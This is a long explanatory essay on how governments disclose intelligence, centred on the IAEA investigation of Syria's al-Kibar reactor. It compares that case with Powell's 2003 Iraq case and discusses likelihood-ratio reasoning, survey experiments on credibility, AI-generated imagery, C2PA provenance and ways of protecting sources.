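Assad gave his denial to a Qatari newspaper two days before the United States released the photographs, so he did not have to explain them. He said the building was an unused military site, still under construction. AP (2008) reported that he asked whether it was logical to leave a nuclear site without anti-aircraft guns, in open desert where satellites could watch it. The lack of defences is a little odd, but guns around an isolated building would have drawn the attention of anyone studying satellite images, and the Syrians had gone to some trouble to make this one look ordinary.

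After the briefing, the Syrian government repeated its denial and accused Washington of misleading Congress. Five years after Powell's speech, many people were ready to believe such a charge. But Syria was in the best position to refute the American claim, because it could have published the building's plans or shown inspectors what was left of it.

A 1992 decision by the IAEA's Board of Governors required Syria to hand over the design of any nuclear facility, whatever its purpose, "well before construction actually begins". The agency therefore did not have to decide whether Syria wanted a bomb.

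Mohamed ElBaradei, who still led the IAEA, criticised the United States for withholding information that his inspectors needed and Israel for bombing the building before they could see it, which he said undermined "the due process of verification". AP noted that he did not criticise Syria or North Korea in his statement. The State Department dismissed the complaint and said that the agency should begin investigating.

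ElBaradei's complaint about the delay was reasonable. If inspectors had received the photographs in October 2007, they could have asked Syria about particular pipes and rooms while some of these still existed. It is harder to judge what would have happened if the United States had gone to the IAEA before the strike. Syria might have let inspectors in, but it might also have stalled until the reactor was running, when bombing it could have spread radioactive material.

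### What inspectors found in June 2008

IAEA inspectors reached the site on 23 June 2008, more than nine months after the strike. They found that Syria had put up a new building on top of the remains. At an intact reactor, they could have measured the vessel, counted the fuel channels and compared the room with the photographs.

Israel and Syria both destroyed evidence, though Syria probably destroyed more. By the American account, the heavy concrete parts survived both the Israeli strike and Syria's demolition, so inspectors could still have seen them in October 2007. ElBaradei asked for a visit that autumn and Syria refused, according to *Syria Statement* (2008), which the U.S. Mission to International Organizations in Vienna delivered to the Board shortly before the inspection.

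The inspectors could still check some of Syria's arguments. Syria said that the building could not have been a nuclear facility because the site lacked enough treated water and electricity. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on Iran, Syria*, the agency replied that the pumps and power supply its inspectors saw would have been enough for a 25-megawatt reactor, the size given in the original allegation. The inspectors had seen the equipment themselves, but the reactor size they compared it with came from the accusers. They had shown that the American account was possible, but had not ruled out another use for the site.

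The inspectors' samples were much more informative. Inspectors collect dust and soil because work with uranium leaves microscopic particles that are hard to clean up completely. Laboratories found a significant number of particles of natural (unenriched) uranium in a form that results only from chemical processing. The IAEA (2009) added that Syria's declared inventory did not include this type of uranium.

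Syria answered that the uranium must have been "contained in the missiles that were dropped from the Israeli planes", in a letter that the IAEA (2008) quoted in its first report on the case. The letter also complained that somebody had leaked the results to the press for political purposes. Some munitions contain uranium because it is very dense, but they normally use depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment, and these particles were natural uranium. The agency asked Israel for information about the missiles and studied the particles' composition and shape. By February 2010 the IAEA (2010) had judged it improbable that the uranium had come from missiles.

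The uranium particles gave the American claim its first strong support from evidence that no government had supplied. Officials in Washington had not predicted them, and had said that the reactor contained no fuel when Israel bombed it, so finding uranium there was, if anything, slightly unexpected. The particles showed that somebody had brought processed uranium to the site, which is hard to reconcile with an ordinary military building, but they did not show that the building was a reactor.

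Syria's purchases were weaker evidence. The agency asked about pumping equipment, graphite and barite, a mineral that builders can add to concrete to block radiation. Syria said all of these were for civilian purposes. In September the IAEA (2010) reported that the pumps and graphite could also have supported building a reactor, and that its information did not support Syria's explanation for the barite. The agency had asked for the project documents twice in 2009 and was still waiting. Syria disputed what the goods were for but not that it had ordered them, so it hardly mattered who had first told the agency about them.

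The Institute for Science and International Security (2009), an American research group, wrote that a North Korean company called Namchongang had helped Syria obtain material for the reactor, and wondered whether this included the purchased graphite, barite and pumps. The IAEA asked Syria about a North Korean trading company with an office there, and Syria denied the allegations.

### Refusal, assessment and a divided vote

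Syria did not let the inspectors return to the site or see technical documents about the building, the remaining debris and salvaged equipment, or three other places that might have been connected with the project. Syria said that all four sites were military and non-nuclear, so its safeguards agreement did not require it to say more (IAEA, 2011). But the inspectors were still trying to determine whether the sites were nuclear.

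Satellite images showed the agency that Syria had landscaped the three other sites and removed large containers shortly after the inspectors asked to visit, according to a December 2008 article by the Arms Control Association. That looks like another clean-up. The agency could see it without American help, but could not see what was in the containers. A senior UN official said at the time that the agency had no information linking any of the three sites to making fuel or extracting plutonium.

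The US diplomats in Vienna argued that the case exposed a gap in the inspectors' powers. Syria had accepted ordinary safeguards but not the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives the IAEA more ways to check whether a country has declared everything.

In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. This conclusion was only partly independent of the American evidence, because the agency used all the information it had. Its own samples and observations made the claim more credible. But it found no reactor parts in the ground, and the photographs were the only detailed evidence of the building's interior. The agency offered no judgement on the three other places.

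On 9 June 2011, the IAEA Board adopted a resolution that found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council. Only 17 of the 35 members voted for it, while six voted against and 11 abstained, according to diplomats quoted in Naharnet's *IAEA Reports Syria to Security Council over Secret Reactor Claims*. Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment (2011), who was in Vienna that week, had thought the draft looked straightforward when he first read it.

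Russia, which voted against the referral, allowed that there might have been some wrongdoing but argued that the site "no longer exists and therefore poses no threat" to international peace and security, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*. The argument has some force, because the Security Council deals with threats to peace and not with every broken agreement, but accepting it would reward a government for destroying the evidence.

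The UN Secretary-General sent the finding to the Security Council a week after the vote, but the Council never adopted a resolution on the reactor. Russia and China, which could have vetoed a resolution, had opposed the referral. Brazil, India and South Africa, temporary Council members that year, had abstained.

In February 2012 Syria told the IAEA that it would reply in detail later, citing the security situation in the country. By August 2023 it had not done so.

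### Israel's admission and Assad's last concession

Israel publicly acknowledged the bombing on 21 March 2018, in a statement by its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Few people by then doubted that Israel was responsible. The statement added little to the evidence about what the building was, since Israel had supplied much of the original intelligence and was defending its own decision.

Assad himself let inspectors return in 2024. Rafael Grossi, who now leads the IAEA, met him in Damascus that March, and in June inspectors visited two of the three other places and took samples. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2024) said Syria had promised access to the third before November. Rebels overthrew Assad in December.

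The results came out in September 2025. Inspectors had sampled all three places and found many particles of processed natural uranium at one of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). Syria had previously blamed Israeli missiles for uranium traces, but they were an unlikely source here because Israel had not bombed that location in the strike. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Finds Uranium Traces in Syria Linked to Site Bombed by Israel* reported that the new authorities had no explanation. But the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, had agreed that June to give the agency unrestricted access, and Grossi had asked to return to the reactor site, read the documents and interview people who had worked on the programme.

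### The uranium store

On 17 July 2026 the Syrian government wrote to the IAEA that it had found nuclear material at a site the Assad government had never declared. Grossi visited the site, outside Damascus, in August. His inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there. Drawing on the agency's confidential findings, Zappei (2026) reported in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* that some 55 tonnes were in fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste. Grossi also saw a large store of graphite, which he linked to al-Kibar.

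American intelligence and diplomacy had a part in this. According to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026), the visit followed an American effort to reach understandings with Syria and Israel. The United States and Israel had also been watching a place they called "Site 99", where Israeli officials said Assad's government had stored material from the reactor project. Davenport (2026) noted in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* that a week before the visit, American officials had described the material as yellowcake, a refined uranium ore. But the inspectors found metal, most of it already made into fuel.

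A government could not easily fake 55 tonnes of uranium fuel rods for inspectors who can weigh and test them. This evidence was stronger than the particles from 2008 and depended less on anyone's photographs. Syria's new rulers have obvious reasons to blame Assad and please Washington, so relying only on their word would have been a serious weakness.

The agency's newest report on Syria went to governments on 1 September 2026. Inspectors had visited the reactor site on 29 August and confirmed that the cooling system workers had excavated there was "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor", according to AP's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). In 2008 the United States had published images of cooling pipes running from the Euphrates, so the excavation directly tested that part of its account. Burial had kept inspectors from the remains for 18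 years but had also preserved some of them.

The IAEA also thought that one of the three other places was for converting uranium or making fuel, another for storing construction materials, and the third for storage and "planned reprocessing activities". Fuel and reprocessing were the two gaps that reporters had asked about in April 2008. The new findings therefore support the claim that the plutonium was meant for weapons, which American agencies had held with only low confidence. They also suggest that Lewis was right to doubt that Syria would depend on foreign fuel, since the IAEA reported that Syria had made the fuel at home.

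Press accounts differ on how firmly the agency now describes the building. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, wrote that the report confirmed it was a reactor under construction. Eight days later Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, wrote that the agency had confirmed it was "very likely" one, repeating its 2011 wording. Under either description, there is little reasonable doubt that the building was a reactor, since the fuel, the graphite and the cooling system are all accounted for.

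On 9 September the Board ended its finding against Syria. No member objected, whereas barely half had supported the original finding in 2011. The evidence was better by then, but the decision was also politically easier, because governments reluctant to condemn Assad could now praise his successors. The Board acted before the excavation was finished and before the laboratory had returned results from the latest samples. It asked Grossi to keep reporting and encouraged Syria to continue digging, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe*.

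Murphy (2026), in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*, reported Grossi's statement that the reactor was almost complete and of a type that is very efficient at making material for nuclear weapons. Grossi said the former government's intentions "cannot be judged", but he thought it "very possible" that Syria had set off explosions during the clean-up to hinder an investigation.

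Outsiders have tested the North Korean connection least. In 2011 the IAEA said that information it had received suggested North Korean help, which is much weaker than finding the evidence itself. The Institute for Science and International Security said the September report still left gaps about North Korea's cooperation and the full extent of the reprocessing project. Grossi told reporters that nobody had asked him to investigate North Korea's part further (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*). The public case for the connection still consists largely of what American officials presented in 2008, including reports of visits and cargo that no outsider has been able to check.

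## What makes disclosed evidence persuasive, and what makes it checkable?

A claim can convince most of its audience and still be false. About seven in ten Americans who had followed Powell's speech thought he had proved that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but the search after the invasion found no stockpiles. The claim about al-Kibar was true, yet Joseph Cirincione had rejected the idea of a Syrian weapons programme before the United States published its photographs. He told the journalist Seymour Hersh that Syria lacked the technical, industrial and financial means for one. He said that suspicions had arisen every so often in the 15 years he had followed the subject, and that investigations had found nothing. The magazine Commentary reported that he later admitted his mistake, saying "no one bats 1000". Those false alarms were a good reason to doubt the next one, but they could not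 rule out a reactor that Syria had carefully disguised.

People can also believe a claim without wanting to act on it. Nancy Moody, who owned an industrial gas business in Pennsylvania, told the Los Angeles Times that she had found Powell very convincing but did not see "what's the rush". In mid-February 2003, Gallup asked Americans how they would feel if the government did the opposite of what they wanted. Only 29% favoured an invasion and would be upset if it did not happen, while 30% opposed one and would be upset if it did. Most of the others had a preference but would not be upset if the government went against it. Opinions held that loosely can change after a good speech and revert within two weeks.

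A claim is checkable, whether or not it is persuasive, when someone who does not trust the accuser can examine something that might count against it. Powell's drawings of mobile laboratories impressed people, but nobody could test them, whereas inspectors could measure the aluminium tubes, which looked dull on a slide.

### How the two disclosures compare

| | Powell, 2003 | Al-Kibar, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
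| Authenticity | Iraq suggested that the recordings were fakes but gave no evidence; later disputes were mostly about what the exhibits meant | Officials withheld the photographer and the dates, but the pictures fitted satellite images and the concrete that Syria's demolition exposed |
| Identification of the object | Weak for the bunkers, trucks and tubes; drawings took the place of photographs of the mobile laboratories | Strong for a reactor, weaker for North Korea's part in it |
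| Rival explanations | Powell discussed one for the tubes and left out others that American analysts had raised | Officials discussed several, and a CIA team had spent a week looking for more |
| Independence of sources | One fabricator supplied nearly all the information about mobile factories | Israel supplied much of the original intelligence; satellite images and later inspectors' samples supported it |
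| Stated confidence | No grades, and often "no doubt" | Four judgements, graded from high to low |
| What others could inspect | Tubes, missiles and hundreds of sites, with inspectors already in Iraq | Buried ruins; inspectors found uranium particles in 2008 and examined the cooling system in 2026 |

Powell's case was weaker in most of these respects, but it was easier to check at the time. Inspectors were already working in Iraq, whereas Syria had buried the al-Kibar site before the United States published any evidence.

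Authenticity matters less than people tend to assume. Most of the argument over Powell's recordings would remain even if everyone agreed they were genuine, because authenticity doesn't clarify an ambiguous order. In an article republished by Columbia Gorge News (2026), Brian O'Neill, a former American intelligence official, similarly argued that an intercept shows only that somebody said something. The speaker may not have known the truth, and later reports may have contradicted him.

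### How far one piece of evidence should move a belief

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the starting odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds, which can then be converted to a probability. Someone who thinks a claim is as likely as not starts at odds of 1 to 1, so a ratio of 3 makes the odds 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. Evidence that is equally probable whether the claim is true or false has a ratio of 1 and should not change the person's belief, even if it looks alarming.

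The numbers below are inventions that show how the arithmetic works. Nobody has measured the real ones.

| Invented example | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes that could work in a centrifuge | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% |
| Photographs of a reactor's interior | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | 99% |
| The same photographs, with a 10-point chance of forgery | 0.9 | 0.11 | about 8 | 89% |
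| Four independent sources, each with a ratio of 3 | – | – | 81 | 99% |
| Four sources that all repeat one source | – | – | 3 | 75% |

In the tubes example, the claim is that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges. An army would also buy strong, carefully made aluminium tubes for rockets, so the evidence barely separates the two explanations. An analyst who asks only whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge will miss this and be impressed by the 0.9. The tubes also had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared, a fact that CIA analysts had and set aside. Suppose that such a match has a probability of 0.9 if the tubes were for rockets and 0.1 if they were for centrifuges. Belief that they were for centrifuges then falls from 53% to 11%.

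Photographs of a reactor vessel are strong evidence because very few other buildings contain anything similar. The 10 points for forgery are the chance that somebody would produce such pictures if no reactor existed. Once a viewer allows for that chance, sharper pictures hardly help. Even if the photographs could show only a reactor, so that the 0.01 dropped to zero, belief would rise only from 89% to 90%. To become much more confident, the viewer needs a reason to think the pictures are genuine, or evidence from another source.

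The starting belief matters too. A sceptic mindful of Cirincione's 15 years of false alarms might have begun with a 10% estimate that the building was a reactor. The photographs would raise his estimate to 91% if he trusted them, but only to 48% if he allowed the same 10 points for forgery. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same slides and still disagree about whether the building is a reactor.

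Independent sources multiply the strength of the evidence, so four moderately credible witnesses can be as convincing as one excellent photograph. If the witnesses are all repeating a story they heard from the same place, those after the first add nothing. Powell's listeners counted four sources on the mobile laboratories, but nearly all the information came from one.

### Why a clean bunker could not prove concealment

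Powell said that inspectors had found nothing in the bunkers at Taji because Iraq had "sanitized" them. If they had found chemical shells, he would have called that proof too, but finding shells and finding nothing cannot both support the same claim.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Iraq did keep chemical weapons at Taji but would move them before 70% of inspections. Inspectors would then have a 70% chance of finding a clean bunker if the claim was true, and a 100% chance if it was false. A clean bunker should lower belief in the claim from 50% to 41%, while finding weapons should raise it to 100%. Good concealment makes a clean bunker weaker evidence of innocence, but doesn't make it evidence of guilt. Someone who would raise their belief whatever the inspectors found could do so before the inspection, so the inspection can't justify the increase.

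Besides the empty bunker, Powell could point to the departure of the guards and truck. Their departure would have been suspicious if it had come just before the inspection and such trucks seldom moved, but his two pictures were taken weeks apart, which weakened that argument.

The American reading of Syria's clean-up passes the same test. If Syria had left the ruins alone and invited inspectors in, that would have counted in its favour, so burying the site and refusing a visit could reasonably count against it.

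### Why listeners doubt an interested speaker

A false statement is almost as easy to make as a true one, so a listener has to consider what the speaker would have said if the facts had been different. Economists call such statements cheap talk. A government that wants a war whether or not the other side has weapons will accuse it of having them in either case. The accusation alone is then equally likely whether it is true or false, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 1, and a sensible listener ignores it. A speaker who wants much the same thing as the listener has less reason to mislead, so the statement is more informative.

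A speaker with a stake in the outcome can also choose which evidence to show. O'Neill thinks the American government's files almost certainly contain a report that appears to support nearly any serious allegation, because agencies keep material they later doubted or rejected. One such report is therefore weak evidence. He was writing after President Trump's televised address of 16 July 2026. According to Just Security's *An Initial Readout of Trump's Election-Interference Speech*, Trump released intelligence that he said showed foreign threats to American elections, and in the same speech he urged Congress to pass a voter-identification bill. O'Neill advised readers to ask whether each document was a raw report or a finished assessment, and whether the government had released the caveats and later reports that went with it.

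In the 1980s, the Reagan administration published aerial photographs of Soviet military sites in Latin America without explaining where and how it had taken them. Democrats complained that the administration had picked the photographs for political purposes, as Carnegie and Carson recall on Good Authority.

A statement is more believable when the speaker would lose something if it were false. A witness in court can be cross-examined and prosecuted for perjury. A government can take a similar risk by naming a place that inspectors can soon visit, or by publishing measurements that rival experts can recalculate. It can also admit something that weakens its own case. The officials who briefed reporters in 2008 had little to gain from saying they had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, so that admission made the rest of their account somewhat easier to trust.

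The risk of losing a reputation discourages lies, but it does much less to prevent honest mistakes. Powell risked a strong reputation and lost a good part of it. That risk could lead him to leave out claims he knew were false, but it could not protect him from relying on Curveball, because nobody had told him about the warnings about that source. The damage to his reputation also came after the invasion, too late to help anyone who had relied on his word.

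Sometimes a government offers only its word. On 3 February 2022, Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, for evidence that Russia was planning a fake video of a Ukrainian attack. According to an article on Just Security, Price replied that he had already delivered it, meaning his own statement. Russia's invasion three weeks later proved the broader American warning right, but it did not show whether the plan for a video had existed. Outsiders had better reason to believe the warnings about troops because they could find supporting evidence themselves. An expert interviewed in the Kiowa County Press thought that such open-source material had made the American claims more credible.

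The political scientists Riemer and Sobelman argue that states can publish intelligence to coerce rather than persuade, because disclosure may force an opponent to change plans. They studied Israel's disclosures about Hezbollah's missile production and Turkey's campaign against Saudi Arabia after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. Turkey shared a transcript of the killing with other intelligence services but had not published the recording when Riemer and Sobelman wrote. An opponent who already knows the truth still learns how much the accuser knows. Bush hoped for a similar effect on North Korea. Riemer and Sobelman add that the method can fail against an opponent who is determined or cares little about international pressure.

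### How audiences respond in experiments

Who makes an accusation can matter even when the accusation stays the same. In *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, Chaudoin and Lim (2025) surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey in October 2024. Everyone read that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. One group also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, and another that the International Criminal Court had.

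They based their predictions on a simple model of a listener who keeps a mental tally of how often a source has been right or wrong:

belief after the accusation = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × w)

Here p is the listener's earlier belief that the accused is guilty, r is the number of times the source has been right, and w is the number of times it has been wrong. A listener who starts at 50% and remembers the source being right eight times and wrong twice moves to 80%. If the same listener instead remembers four right and six wrong, their belief falls to 40%, so the accusation backfires.

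In the model, an accusation also affects the accuser's reputation. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the accused is guilty and remembers the source being right eight times out of ten. The accusation raises the listener's estimate of guilt to 31%, but it also lowers trust in the source from 80% to about 76%, because the claim is surprising. A government that tells an unexpected truth may therefore lose some credibility until somebody confirms it.

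People who read the American accusation were, on average, slightly less inclined to think Russia guilty than people who read no accusation. Belief in Russia's guilt fell most, by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, among those who had thought Russia probably guilty but distrusted the United States. Trust in the United States also fell by about 1.5 points. The court's accusation had almost no average effect because it moved people in opposite directions. Ratings of Russia's guilt rose from about 62 to 65 among those who trusted the court and doubted Russia's guilt, and fell from 77 to 74 among those who distrusted the court and thought Russia guilty.

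These results only partly fit the model. Even people who trusted the United States did not become more convinced when it made the accusation. The model also treats a distrusted source as one that is usually wrong, so its accusation counts as evidence against the claim. But if a government accuses its rivals regardless of the facts, its accusations are uninformative, and the rational response is to ignore them. Respondents also read a single sentence, with no evidence, about a war that had been in the news for more than two years. The experiment measured the effect of naming the accuser, and photographs might have been more persuasive.

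Chaudoin and Lim advise governments such as the United States to make their accusations through international organisations. Respondents in all four countries surveyed trusted the court more, by 18 points in Turkey and 5 in India. The al-Kibar case offers some support for this advice, since the IAEA's findings gave sceptics a source other than the US government.

Americans also respond much more favourably to claims about who carried out a cyberattack when the claims come from independent experts rather than intelligence agencies. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2022) found this among both Democrats and Republicans. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* found that when the culprit is uncertain, people rely on their existing views of the suspected country and are more willing to give an ally the benefit of the doubt. This may help explain why so many governments readily believed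 the worst of Saddam Hussein.

*Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos, 2021) found in survey experiments that independent commercial satellite images shift public opinion, and that they strengthen or weaken the effect of official statements depending on what they show. In 2018 Trump announced that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat, but within months analysts using commercial images had identified 13 hidden missile bases there.

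Visible secrecy can itself be harmful. *Classified or Coverup?* (Nyhan 2016) describes an experiment with 2,524 people on the crash of TWA Flight 800, an airliner that exploded near New York in 1996. Investigators blamed a fuel tank, but conspiracy theorists blame an American missile. Some participants read three official documents that supported the investigators. Others read the same words with black boxes printed over blank spaces, so that the government seemed to have removed something. A control group read recipes.

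After reading the documents without redactions, 18% of people leaned towards the conspiracy theory, compared with 24% of those who read them with fake redactions and 26% of the control group. The fake redactions cancelled most of the benefit of the evidence, though they hid nothing. People spent about as long on both versions, so inattention does not explain the difference, and a second experiment gave a similar result. The documents concerned an American accident rather than a foreign weapons programme, but the finding should worry any government that publishes redacted intelligence. Real redactions also remove information, so they may weaken the evidence more than Nyhan's fake ones did.

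An intelligence agency's reputation can also make a claim more persuasive than its evidence justifies. The NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, compares Kennedy's case against the Soviet Union in 1962 with Powell's against Iraq. It argues that in both cases the resources and reputation of the American agencies made the problem seem more serious and helped to justify drastic action. It is sensible for people who cannot judge whether a tube is meant for a centrifuge to rely on an agency's reputation, but that reputation supported Powell's false claim as much as Kennedy's true one.

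### How much two cases can prove

The 2003 and 2008 briefings differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Their timing and requests differed, and an audience has less reason to resist a claim when nobody is asking it to support a war, as in 2008. Powell also made dozens of claims about things Iraq might have hidden anywhere in a large country, while the officials in 2008 had to explain one building.

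Hindsight makes the comparison look clearer than it was. Anyone who knows that the reactor was real will notice the careful matching of windows and ducts, and may overlook the secret dates and the missing reprocessing plant. If al-Kibar had turned out to be a decoy, critics would list those omissions as obvious warnings.

One remedy is to compare claims within each case. Powell was right about the range of the al-Samoud 2 missile, which experts could calculate, and wrong about the mobile factories, which rested on testimony. That fits the idea that checkable claims are safer, although the forged letters about uranium from Niger were checkable too. Outsiders can find out whether a checkable claim is true, and a government that expects a check has a reason to be careful.

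We can also look at what people concluded before they knew the answer. The State Department's intelligence bureau objected to many of Powell's claims before he spoke, so some of the weaknesses were visible without hindsight. Cirincione was right to suspect the defectors of exaggerating, but he was too impressed by the drone, and he was wrong about Syria. A good specialist with the public evidence could do better than the average viewer and still make serious mistakes.

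The arithmetic is more certain than the comparison because it doesn't depend on either case. Four people repeating one story would count as one witness even if Curveball had told the truth.

### Handheld photographs in the age of generated images

The al-Kibar photographs would meet more suspicion today. On 30 July 2026, Google gave Google Earth users a tool that could generate images with AI in seconds from its satellite, aerial and 3D-mapping data, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google Launches New Satellite Image AI Tool, Alarming Researchers* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) said the feature had made "being evil a whole lot easier". Google paused it the next day after journalists, human rights advocates and open-source analysts protested, according to NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes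 in the sky* (Brumfiel, 2026). Other image generators are still available.

Governments and their supporters already use fabricated images as proof. Russian sources were using AI-generated videos to claim control of Ukrainian territory that Russia had not seized, according to *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026).

The same technology helps people deny genuine evidence. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) argue in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that every side in a war can use it to create lasting doubt about a documented event. Their article opens with American strikes that hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab in February 2026. Such denials are much older than AI, as the Soviet response in 1962 and the Iraqi response in 2003 showed. But listeners now know from experience that convincing fakes are easy to make,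 so the claim that evidence is fake sounds more plausible.

In the invented example, raising the chance of forgery from 10 to 30 percentage points lowers belief in the reactor from 89% to 74%. If inspectors then find uranium particles, and such a find is 20 times more likely if there was a reactor than if there was not, belief rises to 98%. The possibility of generated images makes photographs weaker evidence, but it does not weaken soil samples or fuel rods that inspectors have collected themselves.

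Comparing an image with others also still works as a check, if the others come from independent suppliers. *Satellite Imagery, manipulation and account transparency* (Strick, 2026) described a Russian military site near St Petersburg that somebody had hidden on Yandex Maps, a Russian service, under repeated squares of fake forest. Images from other providers showed the buildings and roads underneath. Such a comparison would have helped less at al-Kibar, where independent satellites could show the roof and walls but not the reactor hall.

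Comparing the interior photographs with the concrete rooms that Syria's demolition exposed would also be a weaker check today. The public first saw the photographs six months after the demolition, and had only the officials' word that they were taken before it. In 2008 few people would have imagined a forger studying the ruins and drawing a reactor to fit. An image generator would make that much easier, so a sceptic would want proof of when the photographs were taken.

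### What provenance records can show

The provenance of a picture is its origin and history. The main standard for recording it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that grew out of projects at Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. A camera or program that follows the standard attaches a manifest, a set of statements about the file's origin, edits and any use of AI. It then signs the manifest digitally so that software can detect later changes to those statements. Leica released the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

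Ordinary photographs also include details of the date and device, but anyone can edit those details. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) therefore reserves the term "secure provenance" for records with a cryptographic signature.

A valid signature supports a narrower conclusion than many viewers will assume. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) lists only two security claims in the C2PA specifications: software can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to certain parts of the file. Other parts fall in an "exclusion range", where changes can go unnoticed. The standard was never meant to determine whether a picture is authentic, and the paper criticises advocates who have suggested otherwise.

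*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a signature also cannot establish that the scene was real. A camera can sign a photograph of a stage set, or of a screen that displays a fake. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), an honest signer can attach a misleading statement, and an attacker can replace one manifest with another. Valid credentials on Powell's satellite photographs would not have revealed that the trucks in them were fire trucks.

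Missing credentials prove even less, because they are optional and disappear when somebody takes a screenshot, converts the file or uploads it to most platforms. A photograph without them might be fake, or it might be genuine and have been sent through an ordinary messaging service. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* suggests combining the credentials with a watermark, a hidden pattern in the image itself. The watermark holds less information but can survive copying and lead a reviewer back to the full credentials. If the two don't match, the reviewer has a definite reason to investigate.

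For the al-Kibar photographs, the most useful item in such a record would have been a trustworthy date before October 2007. A signature added by the American government at the briefing would have shown only that nobody had altered the pictures since their release. A signature the camera made as it took each picture could have supported the date, but it might also have recorded the place and the device, which Syrian investigators looking for the photographer would have wanted to know.

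## How can a state share proof without revealing how it got it?

The details that help outsiders verify a photograph, such as its date and exact viewpoint, would often also identify the photographer. The officials who released the al-Kibar pictures withheld those details and asked reporters to trust them. A government that wants to offer more than assurances can edit the evidence, replace it with something less sensitive, show it to fewer people, or help someone else find the same thing. Governments have tried all four, with mixed results.

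### Editing the evidence

A state can remove whatever would identify a source and release the rest, which intelligence officers call "scrubbing". What remains often lacks the evidence the audience needs. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance*, a book on how international organisations handle confidential information, gives the example of peacekeepers who hear only that somebody has broken a ceasefire. They cannot confirm the claim or tell where to look for more evidence. Scrubbing also removes the precise details that might persuade a listener who suspects the accuser of bias.

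Cuts can also change what the evidence seems to mean, as they did with Powell's recording about the "modified vehicle".

Even careful editing leaves some risk to the source. Jones (2026), in *Out of the Shadows*, a US Army War College study of American intelligence sharing over Ukraine, points out that every declassified report identifies an organisation or person the United States is secretly watching. The target can then improve its security. During the conflicts in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves. According to an account that Carnegie and Carson quote, this alerted Serbian leaders, who were able to go back, destroy the graves and scatter the evidence. Learning that somebody had found the graves was enough for them to do this, even without knowing anything about the drones' cameras.

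The harm from a disclosure therefore depends on what the target can do with the information. Carnegie and Carson note that disclosure does little harm if the target already knows about the method, will soon learn of it anyway, or can't afford to respond. A government may discover that a satellite is watching its nuclear plant but lack the money to rebuild it underground.

### Publishing a commercial picture instead

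When a secret satellite has photographed something important, a government can sometimes publish a commercial image of the same place instead. Anyone can buy that image, compare it with a rival company's and ask an independent expert about it. Publishing it doesn't reveal how sharp the secret pictures are, but it does show the target that somebody is interested in the site. If the site is an ordinary-looking building in a desert, the target may wonder who drew attention to it.

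Western governments and news organisations used open sources in this way before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. A War on the Rocks article argued in May 2022 that this made their warnings more compelling than vague references to secret sources would have.

This method works well for tanks in a field but fails when the important evidence is indoors, like the reactor at al-Kibar, or exists only in a conversation.

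### Briefing allies and legislators in private

People at a closed briefing can see more of the evidence and question the analysts who worked on it, but a spy or poor security in an ally's service could expose the source. The briefing also persuades only the people in the room, who are often not the ones whose support the government needs. Carnegie and Carson imagine that the United States wants the IAEA's Board to act against a country. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

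Leaving allies out can do damage. *Beyond NOFORN* (Corbett and Danoy, 2022) quotes a former official who said that members of a coalition find out about the small meetings they were not invited to, and "trust is lost". NOFORN is a label that American agencies put on reports that no foreigner may see. Each agency decides what it will release, and the rules normally allow it seven working days to answer a request, which is slow in a crisis. Another interviewee said the United States had no policies for sharing information, only "information security policies and information sharing exceptions to those policies".

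Private briefings for legislators have a different weakness, because members who notice a false public statement may be unable to prove that it is false. Carl Levin, a Democratic senator, had seen classified figures on how many suspected weapons sites in Iraq the CIA had described to UN inspectors. On 11 February 2003, CIA director George Tenet told an open hearing that the agency had given the inspectors every site of high or moderate value. In *Flawed Intelligence Assessments*, a Senate speech, Levin (2004) recalled telling Tenet in public that this was wrong and that the classified numbers contradicted him. But he could not reveal the numbers until the CIA declassified them in January 2004, ten months after the invasion.

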